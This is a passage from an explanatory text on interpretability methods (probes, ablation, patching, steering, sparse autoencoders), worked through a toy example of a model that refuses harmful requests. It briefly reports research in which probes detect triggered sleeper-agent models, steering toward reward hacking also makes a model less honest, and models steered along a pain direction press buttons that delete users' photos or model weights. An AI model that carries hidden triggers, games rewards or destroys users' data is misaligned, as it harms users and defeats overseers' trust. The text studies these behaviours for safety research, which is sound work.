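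Real probes make similar mistakes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training, they classified at most 31 percent as harmful, and one probe classified none as harmful. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

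The team then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about making bread. The probes still labelled 63 to 92 percent of these prompts harmful. When GPT-4o reworded some of these harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern, the probes labelled 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned to detect instructional phrasing and trigger words, not harm.

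That conclusion is about probes trained on texts whose wording reveals the label. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where the alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, and always tested them on a type of prompt they hadn't seen. The probes were measured by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models the probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.73. These activations seem to contain information about harm beyond the words.

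How much they contain is less clear. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other authors, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, but 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of these prompts may have been mislabeled by the benchmark's own moderation process, but the probes still seem to have been responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

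### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe will only work if the model arranges the concept along a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models do this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The best-known evidence dates from 2013, when researchers found that subtracting a language model's vector for "queen" from its vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

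The strong version of the hypothesis is that *all* the features a network uses are directions. This is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is that *some* features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute this version, because anyone faced with a counterexample can reply that it wasn't one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

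Lee and colleagues propose a version that can fail. It applies to one model, one layer, one feature and one collection of texts. The feature is linearly represented there if some *W* and *b* exist for which

average over the texts of loss(*Wh* + *b*, correct label) ≤ *ε*

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is and *ε* is the largest average error the researcher will accept. "Does this model represent harm linearly?" has no answer until somebody fills in the rest. In the weapons example, the texts about armed attacks and cooking pass this test easily, but so would a model that had only the weapon coordinate. Passing on a broader collection, with museum labels and requests for help with theft, would mean much more.

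The choice of feature can matter just as much. Researchers first trained probes on Othello-GPT, the small model that keeps an internal record of a game board, to tell black pieces from white ones. These probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy at one layer rose to 99 percent, because the model had organised the board by whose turn it was. Someone who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the board wasn't linearly represented, or perhaps that the model had no record of it. A search for harm could fail in the same way if the model classifies requests slightly differently from the researcher. For this reason, Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to infer from low accuracy that a model doesn't encode a concept.

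### What the probe can learn by itself

A more powerful probe can find concepts that don't lie along a direction, but it can also compute the answer itself. If the activations identify the input, a large enough classifier with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of the inputs, including one that has nothing to do with the model.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave their probes a second task that made no sense. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. A word kept its random tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising the tags word by word. They defined

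selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared probes of different sizes:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes scored about the same on the real task, but the largest one was so good at memorising that its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights could also help. Dropout, the most popular restraint at the time, didn't reliably help. It randomly switches off parts of the probe during training.

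Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works. They also describe the *minimum description length* approach, in which researchers judge a probe by its accuracy and complexity together, and consider a concept more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

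*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success on random tags must come from the probe itself. Activations carry information about which word the model is reading, which is most of what the control task requires. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe got 74 percent of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

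The standard control task wouldn't catch the mistake in the weapons example, which is a more serious limitation for anyone checking for harm. A linear probe with two coordinates can hardly memorise random labels, so its selectivity would be high. It would still mistake the museum label for a threat, because it would be detecting weapon words, a real pattern in the activations, rather than threats.

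To catch a particular shortcut, researchers need a control designed for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on these shuffled labels. All 50 real probes they checked did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

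The researcher in the weapons example could use the same method for harm, shuffling the labels among texts with equally many weapon words. In the original collection, every text with weapon words is harmful and every text without them is harmless, so the shuffle changes no labels, the control probe matches the real one, and selectivity is zero. This would show that the collection can't be used to determine whether a probe detects harm or weapon words.

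### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. Its demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with the weights replaced by random numbers so that the model has learned nothing. A simple probe on the activations could still distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

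A probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, because such a network still consistently turns different words into different vectors. If "wonderful" appears mostly in positive reviews, a probe can learn to detect the word in the activations and use it to predict that a review is positive. The probe learns this association from the film reviews it is trained on, and the network only needs to preserve information about which words they contain.

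The paper's remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative explanation. To test whether training matters, for instance, a researcher randomises the network's weights *B* times, trains the same kind of probe on each random network, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks whose probe does at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means random networks rarely match the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

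Comparison with 100 random networks weakened some familiar results. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer, although the gap grew in the later layers. Part-of-speech probes could be distinguished from those on random networks only in the middle layers. The third test used probes that predict latitude and longitude from a place's name to check whether a small model called Pythia represents where places are. Here the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference from the random networks was clear. So Pythia does build up spatial information,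 but a good deal of it is already in the word vectors.

This kind of probe, applied to these reviews, gives no good evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still do so.

Besides testing a network with random weights, a researcher could shuffle the labels, randomise a single block to see whether it contributes anything, or compare the finished model with a version from partway through training. Most of these checks take little compute. The paper also recommends that researchers report their uncertainty and state what kind of claim they are making, since a common error is to measure whether a probe can read a concept and then report that the network computes it. Dictionary learning carries a similar risk, because it also finds plausible features in random networks.

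The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, and for a concept like harm it is very low. Training could make a model much better at representing which words name weapons. A probe that detects those words would then score higher on the trained model than on any random network, even though it doesn't detect harm.

### The same concept somewhere else

The most demanding test of a probe is to use it on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for predicting the result. Their example is a probe that learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes and then has to classify blue ones. For harm, the two contexts might be requests that mention weapons and requests that don't. In each context, subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives a harm direction,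 *u*. The *abstraction score* α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite. The linear representation hypothesis requires a score of exactly 1 for a yes-or-no concept.

If the scores in the new context roughly follow a bell curve, the probe's error rate there is about

Φ(−α × ‖*u*‖ / 2σ)

where ‖*u*‖ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages in the new context, σ is the spread of scores within each group, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the distance is four times the spread. Then a probe with α = 1 makes about 2 percent errors, one with α = 0.5 makes 16 percent, and one with α = 0 is guessing. Below zero it does worse than guessing, because it points the wrong way.

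The same calculation works for the probe in the weapons example. The cosine between its direction, (2, 3), and the true harm direction, (1, 0), is 0.55. On texts without weapon words, it would make about 13 percent errors, compared with 2 percent for a pure harm probe. The formula assumes someone has moved the threshold to the midpoint between the two groups in the new context, which is why the error rate is so low for a probe that missed the request for help with theft. For texts without weapon words, the midpoint score is 2, not 6.5, so the theft request, which scores 4, would be on the correct side.

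Finding the new midpoint usually requires labelled examples from the new context, which someone reusing a probe hopes to avoid. Keeping the old threshold can make the probe miss most of the prompts it should catch. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

What decides whether a concept keeps the same direction from one context to another? An earlier theoretical paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), proved that concepts do become linearly represented in a simple mathematical model of language. Yang and colleagues instead follow the abstraction score over the course of training, in a simplified network that learns about two yes-or-no concepts. For this network they derive the score at the end of training:

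α = (1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ))

Here *ν*ₓ describes the inputs and *ν*ᵧ describes the targets, the outputs that the network is trained to produce. Each is the strength of the part of a concept that changes with the context, divided by the strength of the part that stays the same. α ends up at 0.6 if both are 0.25, and at 1 if either is zero. Clean labels for each concept make *ν*ᵧ zero, but language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which can make *ν*ᵧ substantial. So under this theory, a language model's harm direction may not carry over fully from one kind of request to another.

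The formula holds exactly only for networks without nonlinear steps, which real networks have. Under the theory, adding ReLU, a common nonlinearity, makes the score depend much more on the inputs, and clean targets no longer guarantee a score of 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, two common families of nonlinearity can only weaken a positive score or leave it unchanged. They tested this on Google's language model Gemma 4, using 18 translation concepts such as English to Spanish. Removing the nonlinearity just before the point of measurement raised the score for all 18. For 17 of them, probes worked on new words at least as well as before, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. Translation pairs are also much more clearly defined than harm.

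Experiments with other concepts suggest that some changes of context matter far more than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a probe for true medical answers still largely worked when the style of language changed, but failed on negated statements and on questions from a different exam. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. When a probe fails like this, the activations may still contain the information. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for whether a model's answer was correct did badly on new kinds of task, but new probes trained on those tasks could do well. The activations still separated right answers from wrong ones, but in a different way than on the original tasks.

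Occasionally a probe works much better than expected on inputs unlike those used to build it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and then to do something harmful. The team took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. None of these examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the resulting direction detected triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions would have separated triggered inputs from the rest. If so, the probe is still a very good detector, but its success is little evidence that the direction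 represents danger.

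## Does the model use what can be read?

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe can read, researchers need interventions.

Suppose the two-coordinate model from the weapons example refuses a request whenever its harm coordinate is above 1, and its weapons coordinate has no effect on refusals. The researcher doesn't know this rule and has only the first probe's mixed direction, (2, 3).

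### Removing a direction

Ablation removes the part of an activation *h* that lies along a direction *u*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h* / *u* · *u*) × *u*

The model then continues its computation from *h*′. A request about an armed attack has the activation (2, 3), so *u* · *h* and *u* · *u* are both 13, and ablation leaves (0, 0). The harm coordinate is now below 1, so the model no longer refuses. This makes the mixed direction look like the cause of the refusal.

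The researcher could discover the mistake by removing one coordinate at a time, or by trying the same ablation on the request for help with theft:

| What is removed | Armed attack (2, 3) becomes | Response | Theft request (2, 0) becomes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed direction | (0, 0) | complies | (1.38, −0.92) | refuses |
| Weapons coordinate | (2, 0) | refuses | (2, 0) | refuses |
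| Harm coordinate | (0, 3) | complies | (0, 0) | complies |

Ablating the mixed direction ends the first refusal only because it also removes the harm coordinate. For the theft request, the same ablation removes less than a third of the harm coordinate, and the model still refuses. A successful ablation shows that something in the removed part matters for those inputs, but it doesn't identify the concept.

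Removing one direction may also leave the concept readable along another. *Amnesic probing*, a method from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, deals with this by erasing everything that a probe can find. In its usual form, the researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe beats guessing. If the directions *w*₁ to *w*ₖ each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the erased activation is

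*h*′ = *h* − (*w*₁ · *h*)*w*₁ − … − (*w*ₖ · *h*)*w*ₖ

The researcher then re-tests the model's behaviour. If nothing changes, the behaviour didn't depend on the erased information, at least not in a form that a linear probe could read at that layer. A change is harder to interpret, because erasure also removes anything else that shares those directions. The procedure would remove only the mixed direction if its examples were all armed attacks and recipes, but only the harm coordinate if it used the broader collection, which includes theft requests and museum labels.

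### Copying from another run

*Patching* replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues write its effect as

effect of *S* on input *x* = *M*(normal run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with *S* replaced)

where *S* is the part that the researcher replaces and *M* is a number describing the output, such as how much more likely the model is to refuse than to comply. The replacement usually comes from a version of the input with some information added or removed, though some researchers use zeros or an average activation.

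If the researcher copies the harm coordinate from the theft request into the run on the museum label, (0, 3) becomes (2, 3) and the model refuses to discuss a medieval sword. Copying the weapons coordinate does not cause a refusal. So the difference in the harm coordinate between these two inputs is enough to change the response. If the inputs were instead an armed attack and a recipe, which differ in both coordinates, copying the whole activation from one to the other would change the response without showing which coordinate was responsible.

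*Interchange interventions* use the same kind of swap to test a whole explanation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether swapping those parts has the effect that the algorithm predicts. If it does, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In the weapons example, the algorithm could be "decide whether the request is harmful, and refuse if it is". Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

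*ĥ* = *A*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*) *A*(*h*target) + *D* *A*(*h*source)]

Here *A* converts an activation to new coordinates, *D* keeps only the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, *I* − *D* keeps the rest, and *A*⁻¹ converts the result back. The new activation takes its value for harm from the source and everything else from the target. If the algorithm and the matching are right, the model should refuse exactly when the source request was harmful. Researchers report the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. Often they train *A* to maximize this share, then test *A* on new swaps.

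The four kinds of text in the weapons example (armed attack, theft request, museum label and recipe) allow twelve swaps between different kinds. All twelve turn out as predicted if the researcher matches "harmful" to the harm coordinate, but only four do if the researcher matches it to the mixed direction. With armed attacks and recipes alone, there are only two swaps, and both turn out as predicted with either match.

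### Adding a direction

Steering adds a direction *v* to the activation, usually while the model is writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* × *v*

where *c* sets the strength. A recipe request has the activation (0, 0). Adding 0.6 times the mixed direction gives (1.2, 1.8), and the model refuses to help with dinner. Once again the mixed direction appears to control refusal. Steering shows that pushing along a direction produces some output, but the model may normally arrive at that output another way.

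Real directions can be just as hard to tell apart. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several refusal directions that pointed different ways but had broadly similar effects when used for steering. Steering can also change more than a direction's label suggests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), steering a model towards reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) also made it less honest. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that the tone had shifted as intended in both cases, so scoring only tone would have missed the garbling.

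The size of a steering effect isn't a good measure of a concept's strength either. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models at similar strengths and measured how far the target emotion's activation moved. The change ranged from 16 units to over 7,000, and much of the difference came from how each model's activations were spread out.

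Barez and colleagues propose three scores that together make a causal claim harder to satisfy by accident. With *M* as before, and *S* as the part under test:

necessity = 1 − *M*(with *S* ablated) / *M*(normally)

sufficiency = *M*(with everything except *S* replaced) / *M*(normally)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

Suppose the two-coordinate model also uses its weapons coordinate to answer whether a text mentions weapons. For armed attacks, ablating either the mixed direction or the harm coordinate ends the refusals, so both have a necessity of 1. But ablating the mixed direction also ruins the answers about weapons. If it affects those answers as much as the refusals, the mixed direction has a specificity of 0.5, while the harm coordinate has a specificity of 1. This difference shows up only if the controls include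 questions about weapons.

### Eight emotions and a sentiment task

Anthropic researchers led by Nicholas Sofroniew found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected the model's preferences, sycophancy and reward hacking. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) asked whether such directions also matter when a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. They used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

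The team took 7,417 texts that people had labelled with one of eight emotions, four pleasant and four unpleasant. To get a direction for each emotion, they subtracted the average activation for the other seven emotions from the average for that one. They chose the layer by how well the directions identified emotions, without looking at the sentiment task. Probes given only a tweet's scores on the eight directions classified its sentiment with 89 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 91 percent in the larger one. Probes given scores on random directions got 53 and 54 percent.

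To steer the model, the team combined the eight directions into one that ran from unpleasant to pleasant. They added or subtracted it at 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of the activation's length, and measured how much this shifted the model toward answering "positive" rather than "negative". The direction had less effect than the strongest of 50 random ones. It had more effect than all 50 only after the team removed the single direction that accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

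The ablation removed all the emotion directions together. Because the eight contrasts add up to zero, they span at most seven dimensions, so the team compared them with random sets of seven. If *Q* is a matrix whose columns are seven perpendicular directions of length 1, the intervention is

*h*′ = *h* − *β* *QQ*ᵀ*h*

where *β* is the fraction removed. With *β* at 1, accuracy on tweets fell by more than 9 percentage points in both models, while removing seven random directions cost less than 1 point. But that comparison is unfair, because activations are much longer along the emotion directions than along random ones. Measured by squared length, removing the emotion directions changed the activations by 4.7 percent in the smaller model and 8.1 percent in the larger, against 0.8 and 0.35 percent for random directions. The team therefore reduced *β* for each tweet until the two changes were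 equally large.

| Accuracy on 600 tweets (%) | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Seven random directions removed | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Emotion directions partly removed, to match | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| Emotion directions fully removed | 77.8 | 77.8 |

On tweets, removing emotion lowered performance by 2.4 points more than an equally large removal of random directions in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews the difference was only about 0.6 points in each model, and neither result was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The tweet results remained significant after correction, though a stricter method left the larger model's result in doubt, and the team had already inspected those 600 tweets in earlier work.

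The models' answers about tweets are sensitive to these directions, but this may not be because the directions represent emotion. The emotion directions contained 57 to 59 percent of the squared length of the direction that separated positive tweets from negative ones, compared with about 1 percent or less for random directions. Removing the emotion directions therefore also removed much of the sentiment, just as removing the mixed direction removed harm. Khan and colleagues conclude that they haven't shown the mechanism to be specific to emotion.

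They also found readable information that the smaller model was not using. A classifier that saw only the model's relative preference for "positive" over "negative" classified 85.9 percent of tweets correctly. Adding the eight emotion scores raised this to 92.1 percent. When the team applied the same classifiers to Amazon reviews without retraining, the gain shrank to half a percentage point.

Random directions are a weak comparison, so it helps that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, also compared pain with related concepts. They extracted a pain direction from 25 models. They then fine-tuned three Qwen models to stop them from answering that an AI doesn't feel pain, and steered them with the pain direction while they chose between buttons. Under steering, the models chose buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 percent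 of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent without it. Fear and random directions of the same length produced far fewer of these choices. Sadness produced some when the other button did nothing, but it was much less likely than pain to make a model prefer a harmful deletion to a harmless one.

This is better evidence of specificity, though part of the separation comes from how the team built the direction. They subtracted the average activation for a set of controls that included fear and negative emotion, and the resulting pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.21 with the negative-emotion direction. When they built both directions against neutral text instead, the similarity was 0.77. The choices also don't look much like attempts to escape pain, since the models pressed harmful buttons that offered them nothing in return. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction mainly disrupts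 the avoidance of harm.

### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can put a model into a state that it never reaches by itself. For example, ablating the mixed direction from the museum label gives (−1.38, 0.92), although none of the four kinds of text has a negative harm coordinate. Tagliabue and colleagues steered models during text generation by adding a pain direction about 60 percent as long as the activation. At three times that strength, most models produced repetition or nonsense.

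Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural range. They also built a small network in which this leads to a wrong conclusion. The network labels an input A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate one of the first two units, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B inputs changes their label to A. But for one of the two B inputs, the label changes because the intervention activates the third unit, which no natural input does. The result could seem to confirm an account of how the network recognises A, even though it relies on a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

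Leaving the natural range doesn't always matter, because a change that doesn't affect later layers can't mislead anyone about the output. In the weapons example, an extremely high weapons coordinate wouldn't undermine a claim about refusals, but it could invalidate a claim about how the model answers questions about weapons.

One reply is to make interventions more natural. When training the map *A*, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of real activations with the same values for the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing the share of successful swaps. In simulated data, maps that kept activations closer to the natural range also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. More natural interventions lower the risk but don't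 remove it, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions depart from natural activations and repeat them in different contexts.

### Backup mechanisms

Ablation can also make a part look unimportant when it isn't. Suppose the model had a second harm coordinate that copied the first, and it refused if either was above 1. Ablating either one alone would leave every refusal in place, so each would have a necessity of 0, and a researcher might conclude that refusals don't depend on harm. Freiesleben's conclusion about the airplane units could be wrong for the same reason.

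The sufficiency score helps here. If the researcher keeps either harm coordinate and replaces everything else with activations from a recipe, the model still refuses requests about armed attacks, so each coordinate has a sufficiency of 1. Ablating both together gives a necessity of 1. But the researcher has to guess which parts to test together, and a model with 1,000 candidate parts has 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups.

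Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, and that parts outside the main mechanism may handle unusual cases. So if removing a component linked to a concept such as harm doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. A proposed circuit for a behaviour is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. They regard their own scores as a starting point, because the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary and a thorough evaluation takes a lot of resources.

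### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect results from interchange interventions can fit more than one explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map *A* can be. As with an overly powerful probe, the map can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

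The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. This gives the restriction some support, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find an exception. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how models encode information. They also argue that once researchers drop linearity, they have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

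Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm several circuits. They propose comparing whole families of networks instead. Two interpretations are equivalent, on their definition, if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test whether two networks share an interpretation, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, its own variant should be closer only about half the time. Each of *n* rounds makes this comparison once from each network's side, and *s* counts how often the variant was at least as close:

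congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If a network's own variant is always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0. If it is closer half the time, *s*/*n* and congruity are both 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers were nearly the same. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also worked on pretrained models completing sentences with the right person's name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models do this one way and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within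 them.

This could let researchers study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way. It still requires them to know which parts matter for the behaviour, and it doesn't identify the algorithm two models share. Two models might refuse requests by the same method and have a congruity near 1, while both respond to whether a request is illegal rather than whether it would hurt anyone.

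## Are the model's own parts human concepts?

A researcher who looks for the concept of harm in a model may find a direction that seems to represent it even if the model actually sorts requests by whether they are illegal. Harm and illegality overlap so much that a harm probe would score well, and ablating its direction would stop many refusals. A researcher who hadn't already thought of illegality wouldn't discover it from these tests. Researchers can instead start from the model's own parts, work out what each one does, and then check whether any of them corresponds to a human concept.

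### More features than neurons

Many neurons, the obvious parts to start with, seem to have several unrelated functions. Barez and colleagues call a neuron *polysemantic* if two distinct concepts activate it strongly and intervening on those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If a language model had a neuron that responded to both danger and cooking, nobody could tell from a high activation whether the model had detected danger.

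The leading explanation has been *superposition*. In 2022, in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, it represented more than two, with some interference between them.

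The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the five directions are evenly spaced, with 72 degrees between neighbours. To read a feature back out, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and sets any negative result to zero.

| Features in the input | Dot products for features 1 to 5 | Final readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
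| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the readout identifies it correctly but understates its size. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the readout misses them and shows feature 2, which lies between them and isn't in the input. But if each feature independently appears in 1 percent of inputs, features 1 and 3 appear together in only one of every 10,000 inputs on average. Such mistakes are then rare enough that storing three extra features is worthwhile.

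Several features change each of the two coordinates in this network. All five change the first, so anyone who studied that coordinate alone would call it polysemantic.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three ways this can happen. The simplest is for features to lie at right angles to one another but not line up with individual neurons. If a network had two neurons and represented harm along (0.6, 0.8) and weapon words along (−0.8, 0.6), it would have room for both features, but each neuron would respond to both. A researcher could separate the features completely by rotating the coordinates. The other two ways are for a network to represent features non-linearly and to build compositional representations that don't consist of features.

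Superposition nonetheless became the field's main concern. In 2024, a researcher wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier they would have put it at the top of their list of open problems.

### Learning a dictionary

If a network packs many features into few neurons, researchers need some way to unpack them. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

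*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list *z* is usually several times longer than *h*, and most of its numbers should be zero for any one input. Each column of *W*₂ is a dictionary entry, a direction that usually has length 1, and the matching number in *z* sets how much of that entry to add. In the original version, training minimises

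loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstructions, while the sum penalises heavy use of the dictionary. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two. Nobody labels any texts or chooses any concepts beforehand. After training, a person or another language model reads texts on which an entry is active and writes a label for it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a dictionary like this. The substitute network that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace refusals is similar, but it was trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from their inputs.

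The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly an entry is present. If an activation contains 2 units of one entry and nothing else, the loss is (2 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is smallest when *z* is 2 − *λ*/2. With *λ* at 0.5, *z* is 1.75 instead of 2. Barez and colleagues describe several variants that avoid this shrinkage. *Top-k* SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the *k* largest numbers in *z*, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. *JumpReLU* SAEs learn a threshold for each entry and leave any number above it unchanged. These variants reconstruct activations more accurately, but Barez and colleagues caution that such gains don't reliably improve results on practical tasks.

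### What dictionaries get wrong

The penalty can also hide the concept somebody is looking for. In the two-coordinate model from the weapons example, a request about an armed attack has the activation (2, 3). A dictionary with separate entries for harm and weapon words reproduces it as 2 × harm + 3 × weapon words, with a penalty of 5*λ*. An entry that points along (2, 3), which someone might label "armed attack", reproduces it equally well on its own at a strength of 3.6, with a penalty of only 3.6*λ*. If the dictionary contains all three entries, the solution with the lowest penalty uses "armed attack" and leaves "harm" at zero. Somebody monitoring the harm entry would then see nothing, even though the model's harm coordinate is 2.

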